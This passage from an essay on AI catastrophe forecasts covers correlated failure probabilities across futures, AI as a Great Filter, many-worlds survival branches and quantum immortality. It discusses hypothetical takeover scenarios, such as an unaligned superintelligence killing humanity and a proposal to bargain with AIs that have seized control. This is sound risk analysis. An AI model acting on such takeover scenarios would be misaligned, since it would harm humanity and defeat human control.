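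*Extinction risk and longtermism*, an online reply to Thorstad, applies a similar distinction to AI. Asteroids and nuclear war can threaten humanity in any year. Superintelligence may kill everyone when it arrives, but the danger may not persist if humanity survives the transition. *Extinction risk and longtermism* adds that nobody knows whether superintelligence is possible, and that this is a single unknown fact rather than a gamble repeated every century. An AI that was on humanity's side and stronger than all its rivals might also remove the other dangers. Thorstad sets that last possibility aside in his paper because it raises too many questions about AI to settle there.

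*Time of perils*, an encyclopedia entry for people interested in effective altruism, describes a broader argument by the researcher Carl Shulman. He thinks existential risk will quite likely approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives, partly because wealth and technology will protect people from natural disasters.

For the forecasts of Soares and Yudkowsky, the distinction between a recurring danger and a single transition matters more than the valuation. They reach 95% because they think one particular step is nearly always fatal, not by adding up small yearly risks over thousands of years. That claim doesn't depend on whether small risks compound over time or whether risk falls after the step.

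### Ten Earths

The critics multiply probabilities across futures instead of years. Suppose that each of ten futures has a 90% chance of ending badly and that they are independent. The probability that all ten end badly is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. For a hundred futures, it is about 0.00003. If each future has a 99% chance of ending badly, it takes more futures to reach a similarly small probability, which is about 0.00004 for a thousand. Given how many futures there really are, even a very gloomy forecaster seems forced to admit that some go well.

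Nobody can inspect the futures that don't happen, so it is easier to imagine ten planets that nobody could distinguish from Earth today, too far apart for any signal to pass between them. From now on, they have different elections, different accidents and different companies in the lead. The planets are causally isolated, since nothing that happens on one can affect another, but this does not imply that they are probabilistically independent.

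Suppose engineers in ten countries each build a bridge from the same drawings, and one bridge collapses. The other nine are thousands of kilometres away, so the collapse cannot damage them. A sensible inspector who hears about it will still close them, because the collapse makes a mistake in the drawings more likely and so raises her probability that the other bridges will fall.

If the inspector already knew whether the drawings were sound, she would learn nothing more about the bridge in Portugal from the collapse in Peru. Each bridge would have its own chance of falling, given its weather and traffic, and the collapses could be fully independent. Her credences about the bridges are linked because all the bridges share the same drawings and she doesn't know whether those drawings are sound. Credences about the ten Earths may also be linked by an unknown fact that all ten share.

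### One unknown fact

Let a forecaster have a credence of 0.3 that alignment is so hard that every future in which someone builds superintelligence fails. She has a credence of 0.7 that it is easier, in which case each future fails with a chance of 0.1, independently of the others. Her probability that any one future fails is

0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37.

For all ten to fail, either alignment must be that hard, or it must be easier and the world must be unlucky ten times over. The probability is

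0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.1¹⁰ ≈ 0.30.

Someone who knew only the average, 0.37, and treated the futures as independent would calculate 0.37¹⁰, or about 0.00005. This is too low by a factor of about 6,000.

| Number of futures | All fail, if independent at 0.37 | All fail, with the shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.307 |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 0.30 |
| 100 | less than 10⁻⁴³ | 0.30 |

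Adding more futures after the first few barely changes the last column. With a million futures it would still be 0.30, because variety among them cannot help if the problem is impossible to solve in all of them.

If the forecaster learned that one of the ten Earths had failed, her credence that alignment is that hard would rise from 0.30 to 0.81 (0.30/0.37), and her probability that the next Earth fails would rise from 0.37 to 0.83. A success would be far more informative, because it would rule out the hypothesis that every future fails. Her probability of failure for each remaining Earth would drop to 0.1.

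### The average of pⁿ

In the general case, let *p* be the chance of failure that all the futures share. The forecaster doesn't know *p*, so she spreads her credence over its possible values. For each value, the probability that *n* futures all fail is *pⁿ*. Her overall probability is the average of these results, weighted by her credences:

P(all *n* fail) = E[*pⁿ*].

The E stands for "expected value", another name for this weighted average. The mistake in the example was to average first and take the power afterwards, which gives (E[*p*])ⁿ. For two or more futures, that number is always too small unless the forecaster is certain of *p*, because the cases in which *p* is close to 1 make up a larger share of the average of *pⁿ* than of the average of *p*.

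Suppose she considers every value of *p* from 0 to 1 equally likely. The average of *p* is one half, and treating the attempts as independent with *p* fixed at one half would give a probability of about 0.001 for ten failures out of ten. The correct probability for *n* failures out of *n* is 1/(*n* + 1), which for ten attempts is 1/11, or about 0.09. This falls towards zero as *n* grows, because she gives no positive credence to *p* being exactly 1. Once *n* is enormous, the probability depends only on her credence that *p* is 1, or so close to 1 that even a huge number of attempts would not produce an escape.

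For simplicity, we can treat Yampolskiy's 99.9% as the probability of catastrophe given that someone builds superintelligence. If it meant that each future had its own real 0.1% chance of avoiding catastrophe, the probability that 10,000 independent futures all fail would be less than 0.00005, so at least one would almost certainly go well. If it meant a 99.9% credence that controlling a superintelligence forever is impossible, the probability that all of them fail would be at least 99.9%, however many futures there were. His comparison with a perpetual motion machine suggests the second interpretation.

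A forecaster can use the formula E[*pⁿ*] even if she thinks *p* is only a way of organising her own opinions, not a real but unknown chance in the world. The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti showed why. Suppose she sees no relevant difference between the futures, so the probability she gives to any pattern of failures and survivals depends only on how many fail. For example, she gives "the first fails and the second survives" the same probability as "the first survives and the second fails". Statisticians call a sequence with this symmetry exchangeable. De Finetti proved that if the sequence of yes-or-no cases could go on forever, her probabilities must match those of someone who believes in a fixed chance *p*, is unsure of its value, and treats the cases as independent once *p* is given.

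Treating futures alike is therefore a much weaker assumption than treating them as independent. A forecaster treats them as independent only if she puts all her credence on a single value of *p*, in which case she would learn nothing about the next case from any number of failures. It would be strange to be that certain about *p* for a technology that nobody has built.

The theorem applies only to sequences that could continue without end. In a raffle with two tickets and exactly one winner, the tickets are exchangeable, but if one loses, the other must win, and no shared value of *p* can produce this pattern. A critic who says that some future *must* go well needs futures to be connected in the same way, so that failure in one guarantees success in another. Independence would make a good future very likely at best, and it is hard to see what could connect futures as the raffle connects its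 tickets.

A forecaster may also think that some futures are safer than others, such as one with a strong treaty compared with one where companies race. For each possible state of the shared cause, she should multiply the futures' separate chances of failure, then average the results, weighted by how likely each state is. Suppose that if alignment is easier, five treaty futures each have a 0.1 chance of failing and five race futures each have a 0.5 chance, while if alignment is hard, all ten fail. The chance that all ten fail is still about 0.30.

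The same arithmetic applies to years, which can also share an unknown fact. *Extinction risk and longtermism* discusses the Stern Review, a report on the economics of climate change that used an extinction risk of 0.1% a year. At that rate, humanity would have less than one chance in 22,000 of lasting 10,000 years. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks the figure is at least ten times too high, and at 0.01% a year the chance would be 37%. Someone who finds the two rates equally credible should average the survival probabilities, which gives about 18%. Averaging the rates first would give only about 0.4%. A shared unknown can therefore make lasting survival more likely than the average rate would imply, just as it can make universal failure more likely, because it raises the probability that every trial turns out the same way.

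### Would AI end nearly every civilisation?

The closest natural equivalent to the ten Earths would be a galaxy with many civilisations too far apart to influence one another. Astronomers have found no sign of any civilisation but ours. In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues where the others were, and the mismatch between the huge number of stars and the apparent absence of other civilisations became known as the Fermi paradox. The economist Robin Hanson uses the term "Great Filter" for whatever stops nearly all matter from developing into life that spreads between the stars. The filter might lie early, if life hardly ever begins, or late, if civilisations like ours nearly always fail.

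*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) shows how much a probability can depend on whether one averages the uncertain inputs before or after calculating it. In its simplest example, the chance that a civilisation arises at a given star is the product of nine factors, each unknown but between 0 and 0.2. If every factor is set to its average, 0.1, the chance is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then contain about 100 civilisations, and the probability that it contains none is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. Drawing each factor at random from its range instead gives an empty galaxy in 21% of simulations.

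The average number of civilisations is still 100. But the nine factors apply to every star, so if several of them are very low, none of the stars produces a civilisation. The chance of this is E[*pⁿ*], where *n* is the number of stars, 100 billion, and *p* is the chance that a star produces no civilisation. Sandberg and colleagues then did a similar calculation with estimates from the scientific literature and found about a 30% chance that humanity is alone in the galaxy. They conclude that the silence needs no special explanation and is no reason for pessimism about human survival.

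Michael Garrett (2024), an astronomer at the University of Manchester, nevertheless considers a late filter in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*. He supposes that other civilisations arise in the Milky Way and that AI ends most of them within 100 to 200 years of their becoming detectable by radio. On optimistic assumptions, a new civilisation appears about once a century. If each lasts one or two centuries, only one or two exist at any time, so it is unsurprising that astronomers have not found them.

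Such a filter works only if isolated civilisations have a lot in common. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) quotes two conditions from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Virtually all sufficiently advanced civilisations must discover the dangerous technology, and its discovery must lead "almost universally to existential disaster". These conditions are close to the two premises behind forecasts of unconditional doom on Earth.

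Some of Garrett's reasons for thinking that civilisations share a fate concern physics and computing, while others concern motives and politics. AI can improve quickly because it mainly involves information, whereas settling other planets requires energy, materials and protection from a harsh environment. Every civilisation should therefore meet superintelligence while it still lives on one planet. Garrett also expects a superintelligence to see little use in keeping alive biological creatures that use a lot of resources, and he expects rival groups to weaponise AI and regulation to lag behind it. He thinks it likely that all technical civilisations will badly misjudge the change. The facts about energy and computing would plausibly hold on any planet, but the claim about regulation is based only on our own civilisation, whose history isn't over.

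The filter would also have to be extremely reliable. If a new civilisation appeared every century for a billion years, there would have been ten million of them. If 99% failed, 100,000 would have escaped. Sandberg and colleagues make the same objection to self-destruction theories in general. For at least a 50% chance that none had escaped, each civilisation's chance of escape could be no more than about 1 in 14 million, assuming that the civilisations were independent. Garrett's estimate of one or two civilisations at a time rules out even a small minority that survives for millions of years, since the survivors would soon outnumber the rest.

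Astronomers have made this criticism for decades. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) uses the term "monocultural fallacy" for taking an explanation that could plausibly fit one alien culture and applying it to every culture of every species in the galaxy's history. Ćirković (2009), in *Fermi's Paradox*, objects that universal self-destruction requires many local causes to act independently in the same way. He prefers explanations with few causes, such as a gamma-ray burst, an explosion powerful enough to cause mass extinctions across a large part of the galaxy.

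These objections are good against political explanations but weaker against a mathematical or physical obstacle. If controlling a superintelligence were impossible in the way that perpetual motion is, it would be impossible for every civilisation, without a shared event such as a burst having to reach them all. Garrett does not show that control is impossible in this way, and even if he did, his argument would still require nearly every civilisation to build a superintelligence.

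A filter could also work slowly. In the model from *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, a constant risk that halves the number of survivors about every 700 years leaves one civilisation in 10²⁴ after 56,000 years. No single event has to destroy almost every civilisation, but every civilisation has to remain exposed to the danger for all that time. If just one in a million eliminated its risk early on, about one in a million would survive, rather than one in 10²⁴.

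As an explanation for silence, AI has a further problem that nuclear war and disease do not. *Unfriendly AI cannot be the Great Filter* (2015) develops Hanson's remark that a hostile superintelligence "should be visible". An AI that destroyed its makers to pursue its own goals would probably go on to use the resources of other stars, making it the kind of expanding life that astronomers fail to see. Garrett himself notes that a civilisation of machines would be especially well suited to space travel. His explanation works only if AI destroys the machines along with their makers, as in a nuclear war that AI escalates, or if the surviving machines stay at home.

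*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) criticises the idea that all such AIs would stay on their home planets. Whether expansion is rational depends on an AI's goals, and one that wanted to preserve knowledge or reduce risks to itself could have good reason to send out probes. But the paper suggests that these probes might be hard to detect, so their absence from telescope surveys would be weaker evidence than Hanson's remark implies.

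An empty sky does not show that AI is safe, either. *Unfriendly AI cannot be the Great Filter* acknowledges that intelligent life may be so rare that hardly any civilisation gets as far as building AI, and that those that do may usually fail. The early steps would then explain why the sky is empty, and its emptiness would be almost no evidence about the last step.

A forecast of AI catastrophe on Earth requires less uniformity than a Great Filter does, because it does not have to hold for creatures with another biology or societies without rival states. All of Earth's possible futures begin with the same species, governments and methods of building AI, so a shared cause could lead to catastrophe in all of them, even if civilisations elsewhere did well.

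## Whether anyone survives in some quantum branch

People who accept the many-worlds interpretation can object that no shared cause, however thorough it seems, would bring catastrophe in every future. Earth's futures may all begin alike, but quantum events keep making them diverge, and on this interpretation every outcome actually occurs. They would argue that people surely get lucky and survive in at least one branch.

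### How a branch gets its weight

Quantum mechanics describes a physical system with a wave function, which gives each possible state of the system a number called an amplitude. Erwin Schrödinger's 1926 equation describes how the amplitudes change over time. In the textbook account, the wave function also jumps to a single outcome when someone measures the system, and the probability of each outcome is the squared size of its amplitude. Everett removed the jump, so in his account the wave function always follows Schrödinger's equation.

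Suppose a physicist fires one photon at a half-silvered mirror, which reflects half of the light that hits it and lets the rest through. According to the equation, the photon both reflects and passes through. Everything it then affects also does two things, so the detector both clicks and stays silent, and the physicist both hears a click and hears nothing. These two versions of the laboratory soon stop influencing each other and become separate branches. Each branch's weight, which is the squared size of its amplitude, is one half. If the mirror reflected only 1% of the light, there would still be two branches, with weights of 0.01 and 0.99.

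The frequencies seen in experiments match the weights of the outcomes, not the number of outcomes. A physicist who keeps firing photons at the 1% mirror sees a reflection about once in a hundred tries, even though each try has two outcomes. Philosophers disagree about why a weight should guide anyone's expectations when every outcome happens. David Papineau has argued that believers in many worlds can assume that it should, because nobody has a better justification for letting ordinary chances guide us. Others think they can prove that it should from principles of rational choice. In practice, believers in many worlds and sceptics predict the same results.

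If the many-worlds interpretation is true, the branches from the present form a tree like Kripke's, except that every history in it happens. Claim 1 then means that catastrophe happens in all of these branches.

Quantum branching seems to provide many opportunities for an exception to a forecast of catastrophe. By the time anyone builds a superintelligence, small quantum differences will have grown into different weather, accidents and research. The random numbers used to start an AI's training might produce a system that cares about people in one branch, or the first alignment method tried might work in another. Yudkowsky considers many-worlds an established fact and is still a pessimist, so he evidently finds little comfort in this.

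### The program that returns 62

Users of LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss AI risk, argued about whether anyone survives in some quantum branch after someone asked about the "informal many-world model" behind phrases such as "worlds where alignment is easy". One commenter wanted people to stop using quantum vocabulary for ordinary uncertainty, and wrote that under the many-worlds interpretation, AI research could quite possibly kill everyone in every branch that descends from the present.

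The commenter's example was a computer that takes ten minutes to do a calculation whose correct answer is 63. During those ten minutes the computer and its user split into a huge number of branches. The user can't control which one she ends up in, but she can count on seeing 63. If a programming mistake makes the program return 62, it will return 62 in every branch, because the mistake was there before the split. The branches differ in countless ways, such as the spin of an electron, but none of these differences affects the answer.

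Differences between quantum branches can occasionally change the result of a computer's calculation. A cosmic ray can flip a bit in memory, and small timing differences can change the result of a program that does several things at once. Engineers guard against flipped bits with error-detecting memory and, in spacecraft, radiation-resistant chips. If differences between branches often changed results, computers would be noticeably unreliable.

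Humanity's fate might be like the 62. Something already in motion, which nobody understands well enough to predict, may lead to the same ending in essentially every branch. The commenter still hoped for survival and gave it a probability of at least 1%, but based this hope on the limits of human foresight rather than the variety of the branches, so it would be just as reasonable if reality never split.

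Another commenter replied that "in no branch" is an extraordinarily strict condition, and used the computer to show why. Suppose a cosmic ray flips a given register, a small unit of storage, with a probability of 10⁻¹². Suppose also that the calculation fails only if 20 separate registers are wrong, and that, because of error correction, it takes 10 physical flips to make one register wrong. A failure then requires 200 flips, and its probability is (10⁻¹²)²⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁴⁰⁰. If all the world's computers together perform about 10²² operations a second, one such failure would be expected around every 10²³⁷⁰ years. Branches in which it happens still exist. This estimate assumes that the flips are independent. A damaged chip could produce many at once, but that would make failures more common.

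A computer is also about as predictable as engineers can make it, whereas much of the world amplifies small disturbances. Weather is the standard example, but conception may be a more important one for human history. When the body makes eggs and sperm, it shuffles each parent's DNA, and the jostling of molecules helps determine where the strands break and rejoin. A slight change in that jostling leads to a different child. Similar noise can affect whether someone falls ill in a particular week or whether a nerve cell fires. Over several decades, most of a generation could consist of different people.

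### A survivor, or a survivor with weight

The buggy program is a good reply to the argument that branches must end differently because they vary. But it cannot show that every branch ends badly, because in a few branches cosmic rays happen to make even the buggy program return 63. The commenter later conceded that the claim about every branch was a poor example, though possibly still true.

The reply makes it very likely that some people survive any particular AI disaster in some branch. This is slightly weaker than denying claim 1, because a positive weight for surviving until any given date does not guarantee a positive weight for surviving forever, as with the treaty that governments must renew every year. Still, a branch in which people escape once and then remove the danger for good would be enough to refute claim 1, and nothing in physics seems to forbid one.

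A counterexample to the conditional forecast would be a branch in which someone builds a superintelligence with something like today's methods and people survive it. The branch where the AI has lucky starting numbers would qualify, and so would one where the AI's hardware failed at the right moment every time it tried to act. If the first few researchers who worked out how to build a superintelligence all died of aneurysms, and frightened governments then banned the research for good, claim 1 would be false, but the conditional could still be true, as with the lasting treaty.

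So the literal claim that "every branch ends in catastrophe" is probably false if many-worlds is true, even with the condition added. As with the one-in-a-billion treaty path, this makes almost no difference to a forecast if the branches with survivors have tiny total weight. A comment in *Looking for answers about quantum immortality* notes that a room's furniture could turn into a hungry tiger through wildly improbable quantum tunnelling. This is possible whether or not many-worlds is true, and nobody should spend time preparing for it.

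The commenter who defended the surviving branches claimed only that they exist, and considered it an open question whether they resemble ordinary variations in the weather or a freakish series of cosmic rays. Both commenters thought most of the hope for humanity lay in the possibility that people are wrong about AI.

### Seventy-five lucky coincidences

Soares has argued that the branches where humanity survives may have only a tiny weight, in a debate about whether survivors in one branch could rescue people in another. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) proposes that if humanity succeeds at alignment, it should simulate young AIs that have just taken over a world like ours, and give a few planets to those that leave people alive. An AI that really had taken over could not tell whether it was in such a simulation, so it might spare people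 in case it was. But the offer gives the AI little reason to do so if the branches that could provide the reward have almost no weight.

Soares had raised this problem earlier, in comments that Matolcsi's post quotes. He thought the outcome was "grossly overdetermined" one way or the other, and supposed that humanity was 75 coincidences away from victory, each a quantum event with even odds. Each coincidence halves the weight, so the branches in which all 75 happen would have a weight of 2⁻⁷⁵, or about 1 in 4 × 10²².

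He chose 75 based on how much the survivors could offer an AI in a trade. The AI in this example wants as many paperclips as possible and values matter in proportion to its amount. If the survivors control about 4 × 10²² stars in branches with a weight of 2⁻⁷⁵ and offer the AI all of them, the offer is worth about as much to the AI as one star in its own branch. If the branches had any less weight, the offer would be worth too little to trade for even one star.

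The figure is therefore a threshold. Soares wrote that he did not derive it from an estimate of the surviving branches' weight, although he guessed that their true weight was far smaller. His guess applied only if humanity was nowhere near solving alignment, and it counted only survivors whom the people who died would regard as themselves. He thought people were strict about this, and described a friend who tossed a quantum coin for a treat, lost, and mourned that a different person would get to eat it.

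The surviving weight also depends on how many different sets of coincidences would save humanity, so it can be far greater than 2⁻⁷⁵ even if every set requires 75 coincidences. If exactly one set would work, the weight is 2⁻⁷⁵. If 2⁴⁰ sets would each work, and no two of them occur in the same branch, their weights add up to 2⁻³⁵, or about 1 in 34 billion.

### How far back the branches split

At first Matolcsi and Soares were thinking of different starting points. Soares had written about branches that split at the "last minute", which Matolcsi took to mean the final 60 seconds, but Soares meant it loosely. At one extreme he imagined people who can already hear self-replicating factories coming towards them, and who look "very, very dead". At the other, he thought 75 well-chosen quantum events would very likely be enough if they began 50 years ago, because that is long enough to change who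 is born. Points of no return lie somewhere in between. He didn't know whether they came weeks, months or years before the end, but he doubted it was decades.

Including branches that split from ours further in the past adds more survivors but makes them less relevant. For Matolcsi's plan, the problem is that civilisations on those branches have many other lost worlds to rescue besides ours. Matolcsi saw no reason to start from the present rather than from 200 years ago, since his plan needs only a civilisation similar enough to make the same offer. But a forecast of inevitable catastrophe concerns only the futures that follow from the present. A branch that split off in 1976 and is thriving is not one of those futures, so it does not affect claim 1.

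### Uncertainty about the weight

Soares also warned against confusing the weight of the surviving branches with the probability of survival. He wrote that thinking there is "a 20% chance we make it" is different from thinking that people survive in 20% of the branches.

Suppose someone gives equal credence to two hypotheses about computer science. On the first, alignment is easy enough for civilisation to muddle through, and people survive in nearly all branches. On the second, civilisation is nowhere near able to solve alignment, and people survive only in branches with a total weight of 2⁻⁷⁵. Her probability of survival is about 50%, but she is certain that the surviving branches do *not* have a weight of about 50%. If the second hypothesis is true, the good branches she hoped for never existed. As in the previous section, the outcomes share a cause, because the difficulty of alignment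 is the same in every branch.

Matolcsi accepted the distinction but thought the weights were much less lopsided than Soares supposed, at least over a period of years. For example, Taiwan might suffer a nuclear attack that halts advanced chip production, or the president of El Salvador might be persuaded to allow experiments with genetically enhanced babies, which might work. He found it hard to believe that all such events together had less than a 2⁻⁷⁵ chance of leading to success.

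Matolcsi also estimated that anyone who matters to AI safety has at least a 0.1% chance each year of dying, falling ill or losing their career in a scandal. He compared two branches one year from now, one with average luck and one luckier than 90% of the rest, and estimated that the lucky branch would contain at least 0.01 more years of work as useful as Soares's. If this extra work changed the chance of survival by less than 2⁻⁷², a whole year of Soares's work could change it by no more than about 2⁻⁶², or 1 in 5 billion billion. Matolcsi doubted that Soares thought his own work mattered so little.

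Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, made a similar argument about Soares's birth. He assumed that the risk of an AI takeover would be 1 in 10 billion higher without Soares. One bit of quantum randomness around the time of Soares's conception could have decided whether he or a sibling was born. A single bit could therefore change the risk by 1 in 10 billion, which is far more than 2⁻⁷⁵. Going back only ten years, Greenblatt supposed that about ten bits could change the weather or an infection enough to give Soares an extra week of work. Over a 20-year career, that week would lower the risk by about 1 in 10 trillion.

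Greenblatt called his argument "a bit messy" because it averages over facts that might make Soares's work very useful or quite useless. Suppose we have 10% credence that the contest is close, in which case Soares's existence improves the odds by 1 in a billion, and 90% credence that the situation is hopeless, in which case it makes no difference. The average improvement is then 1 in 10 billion, as Greenblatt assumed. But the surviving weight in the hopeless case can still be far below 2⁻⁷⁵, so an average across both hypotheses cannot refute a claim about one of them.

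Soares replied along these lines. He agreed that the weight, starting from now, was well above 2⁻⁷⁵ in some of the situations he considered plausible. If Earth was as doomed as it looked, his best guess was that saving it would still take more than 75 quantum events, but he added that he might not be thinking creatively enough about how to use them. (Whether a nearly settled outcome is worth working on is a separate question.)

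The probability 2⁻⁷⁵ is roughly the chance that seven or eight named people, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance of dying this year, all die this year by coincidence. An accidental nuclear war or a terrible pandemic is enormously more likely than that over a few years, and either could stop AI research for a long time. The survivors could still rebuild their computers and repeat the mistake. But for Soares to be right about a period of several years, the chance that such a delay leads to lasting safety would also have to be astronomically small, and he offers no argument that it is. Matolcsi's view seems more plausible over that period, though Soares's seems more plausible for the last weeks before a takeover.

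Soares later conceded a point to Matolcsi about whether survivors could work out which lost civilisations to simulate, but they did not agree on a number for the weight. Even Greenblatt thought a surviving weight of about 1 in 10 billion would make a trade difficult.

### Splitting the timeline on purpose

Some effective altruists have considered using quantum randomness to make humanity more likely to survive in at least some branches. A quantum measurement would settle an important decision, so that humanity follows one policy in half of the branches and a different policy in the other half. If each policy has a 50% risk of extinction and the two risks are independent, the probability of extinction in both halves is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%, so the probability that humanity survives in at least one half rises from 50% with a single policy to 75%.

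A decision made this way has to be big enough to make the fates of the two halves differ. Choosing the colour of a house would achieve nothing, because the same asteroid or AI would arrive in both. The suggestions included whether a large foundation should invest in an AI company and whether Elon Musk should sell $10 billion of shares, which he had asked his followers on Twitter. The two outcomes don't have to be fully independent. Even with a correlation of 0.8, there is a 55% chance that at least one half survives, a small gain over 50%.

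Nobody becomes any safer, though. A person in either half still faces a 50% risk, and the average weight of the surviving branches does not change:

| | Everyone survives | Half the weight survives | Nobody survives | Average surviving weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No quantum decision | 50% | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Quantum decision, independent risks | 25% | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| Quantum decision, shared fate | 50% | 0% | 50% | 50% |

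The plan lowers the chance that everyone dies in every branch, but it lowers the chance that everyone lives in every branch by the same amount. One critic illustrated this with a choice about whether to speed up AI research, where one option carries a 98% risk of catastrophe, the other carries none, and nobody knows which is which. Choosing by an ordinary coin gives a 49% risk of catastrophe. Choosing by a quantum coin ensures survival in half of the branches, measured by weight, but very probably leads to catastrophe in the rest. Anyone who is pleased that some branches are sure to survive should presumably also be troubled that others are nearly sure not to.

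The plan also has a drawback whenever people have some idea which option is better, because following a coin means choosing the worse one half the time. Its author gave the example of a family held hostage, where a person might reasonably care about saving at least one relative as well as about how many survive.

A more damaging objection is that so many branches already exist that one more split is extremely unlikely to make the difference between no survivors anywhere and a few. Quantum noise in conception also causes much of the splitting without deliberate effort. These points made the author less enthusiastic, but he or she replied that natural splits may leave the branches highly correlated, and that branches which escape only through quantum luck would be very strange, like the one with the aneurysms.

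Another critic asked where the 50% comes from. If it comes from quantum chance, people already survive in half of the branches by weight, and the plan gains nothing. The plan works only if the 50% reflects ignorance about a fixed fact. In the critic's example, a quantum coin picks one of two enormous numbers, and a machine destroys humanity if the chosen number is the product of exactly two primes. Whether each number meets that condition is already fixed, but nobody has worked it out. Using each number in half of the branches makes it more likely that somebody survives in some branch than using one number in all of them.

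### A theorem and an event

The two primes depend on logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about something that logic or mathematics already settles. Uncertainty about which branch one is in is called indexical uncertainty. Before looking, someone might give a probability of one half both to a photon passing through a half-silvered mirror and to the trillionth decimal digit of pi being odd. But the photon passes through in half of the weight, while the digit is the same in every branch. (It is a 2, according to someone who looked it up.)

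Suppose a doomsday machine must decide whether to destroy the Earth by using either the photon, which guarantees that humanity survives in half of the quantum branches by weight, or the alternative, which gives a 50% chance that it survives in all of them and a 50% chance that it survives in none. Many people would choose the photon because some humans are then sure to survive. Whether this is reasonable depends on how the value of survival grows with the weight. If it grows in proportion, the two options are equally good. If it grows with the square root, so that the first surviving branches add the most value, half the weight for certain is worth √0.5, or about 0.71, whereas a 50% chance of all of it is worth only 0.5. One sceptic suspected that the preference comes from the horror of losing every copy of oneself, and had no preference when the machine would kick a puppy instead of destroying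 the Earth.

The same choice can arise between strategies for AI safety. Suppose one plan works if a certain theorem is true, another works if somebody has a clever idea in time, and each condition seems 70% likely to hold. A person who mainly wants humanity to survive somewhere should prefer to rely on the idea, because people will probably have it in some branches but not others, while a false theorem is false in every branch. Someone else might object that this plan accepts in advance the loss of the branches where nobody has the idea in time. The plan could also fail in every branch, because the clever idea may not exist.

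Forecasts of AI catastrophe combine uncertainty about facts that are the same in every quantum branch with uncertainty about events that can differ between branches. Yampolskiy's claim that nobody can control a superintelligence indefinitely is of the first kind. If it is true, it is true in every branch, and people can survive only in branches where they never build a superintelligence or where an endless run of accidents keeps it harmless. The claim that companies will race and governments will fail to agree is more like the second kind, because elections, illnesses and personalities can turn out differently. A pessimist who relies on the political claim therefore has more reason to expect surviving branches with noticeable weight than one who relies on the impossibility of control, even if both give the same p(doom).

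### Quantum immortality and the digit of pi

Some people infer from many-worlds that, from their own point of view, they will never die, because they can only find themselves in branches where they are alive. This idea is called quantum immortality. According to *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality*, the physicist Sean Carroll and the philosophers David Papineau and David Wallace reject it. They hold that people in a branching universe are in the same position as people in an ordinary universe governed by chance. The paper finds their view tenable but argues that it has methodological and metaphysical drawbacks for anyone who accepts many-worlds.

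Miller and Turchin apply quantum immortality to AI with a thought experiment. Before going to sleep, a man guesses the tenth digit of pi, which he doesn't know. During the night, seven quantum coins are tossed, and he will wake only if his guess was right or all seven land heads. The chance of a correct guess is 10%, and the chance of seven heads is 1 in 128.

If he wakes, he should think he probably guessed correctly. His overall chance of waking is 1 − (0.9 × 127/128), or about 10.7%. A correct guess accounts for 10 percentage points of that, so his credence in the guess should be about 93%. But a believer in quantum immortality is already certain tonight that he will wake. He should therefore be about 93% confident in his guess before he goes to sleep, even though being in mortal danger gives him no evidence about the mathematics.

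Another way to reason gives a very different answer. The digit is the same in every branch, so tonight there is a 90% chance that the guess is wrong everywhere. Even if it is wrong, all seven coins land heads in some branch, and the believer expects to wake up in that one. On this reasoning, he should be 90% confident that the coins will save him.

For AI, the guess corresponds to the possibility that the pessimists are wrong about the danger, and the coins correspond to humanity getting extremely lucky. Miller and Turchin consider three responses. A believer could give up on estimating why he will survive, accept that he can predict the digit, or expect to see lucky events already under way, such as growing tension over Taiwan that might interrupt the supply of chips. They call the third a "future anthropic shadow" and say that they have not proved it exists. They also mention that Nvidia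 was expected to make 3 million H100 AI chips in 2024, which does not suggest a shortage.

In a later journal article, Turchin and Miller (2025) conclude that anyone who combines this pessimism with quantum immortality must reject simple Bayesian reasoning about the cause of survival, or go beyond it. They think this could affect investments, among other things. If the pessimists are right and humanity survives by luck, AI will probably have become very powerful, and shares in AI companies could do well.

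The paradox disappears for anyone who sides with Carroll, Papineau and Wallace. Tonight the man's chance of waking is 10.7% and his credence in the guess is 10%. If he wakes, his credence rises to 93%, because waking is evidence for the guess. The paradox arose from treating his survival as certain beforehand, which no friend watching over him would do.

Even if quantum immortality were true, it would mean only that one observer survives. That observer might be alone in the ruins, or a prisoner the AI keeps for experiments. Humanity would still have permanently lost control of its future in those branches, so they would also count as AI catastrophes.

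## Why different paths might lead to the same outcome

The probability that humanity survives depends largely on how much ordinary differences between futures, such as which company is ahead or how an election turns out, affect the outcome. If they rarely change it, a pessimist can be confident about the outcome without knowing which future will happen. Historians similarly disagree about whether great wars and revolutions would have happened even if earlier events had gone differently.

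### Sensitive and insensitive histories

*Historical contingency* (1997), by the philosopher Yemima Ben-Menahem, defines an outcome as contingent to the degree that it is sensitive to initial conditions, and necessary to the degree that it is not. The definition works for AI as well as for the past. When a wide range of starting points leads to the same kind of outcome, the paths converge on it. Because necessity in this sense is a matter of degree, strong convergence on catastrophe would justify a high p(doom) but not the claim that every path ends in catastrophe.

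Convergence is also different from determinism. *Nature and history* (Bouterse, 2016) illustrates this with the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand, which set off the First World War. The plot nearly failed. *History lessons* (Harley, 2014) reports that one conspirator's bomb bounced off the roof of the Archduke's car, and that Gavrilo Princip got his chance to shoot only because the driver later took a wrong turning and stalled. Suppose the exact state of the world that morning fixed all of this in advance. We can still ask what would have happened in slightly different worlds where the driver went the right way. If a great war broke out in most of those worlds, it was close to necessary, but if most of them stayed at peace, the war was contingent even though it was fully determined.

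Harley calls the first picture of the past "inertial" because in it events behave like a heavy body that soon returns to its course after a knock. He calls the second "chaotic" and thinks the right picture depends on the case.

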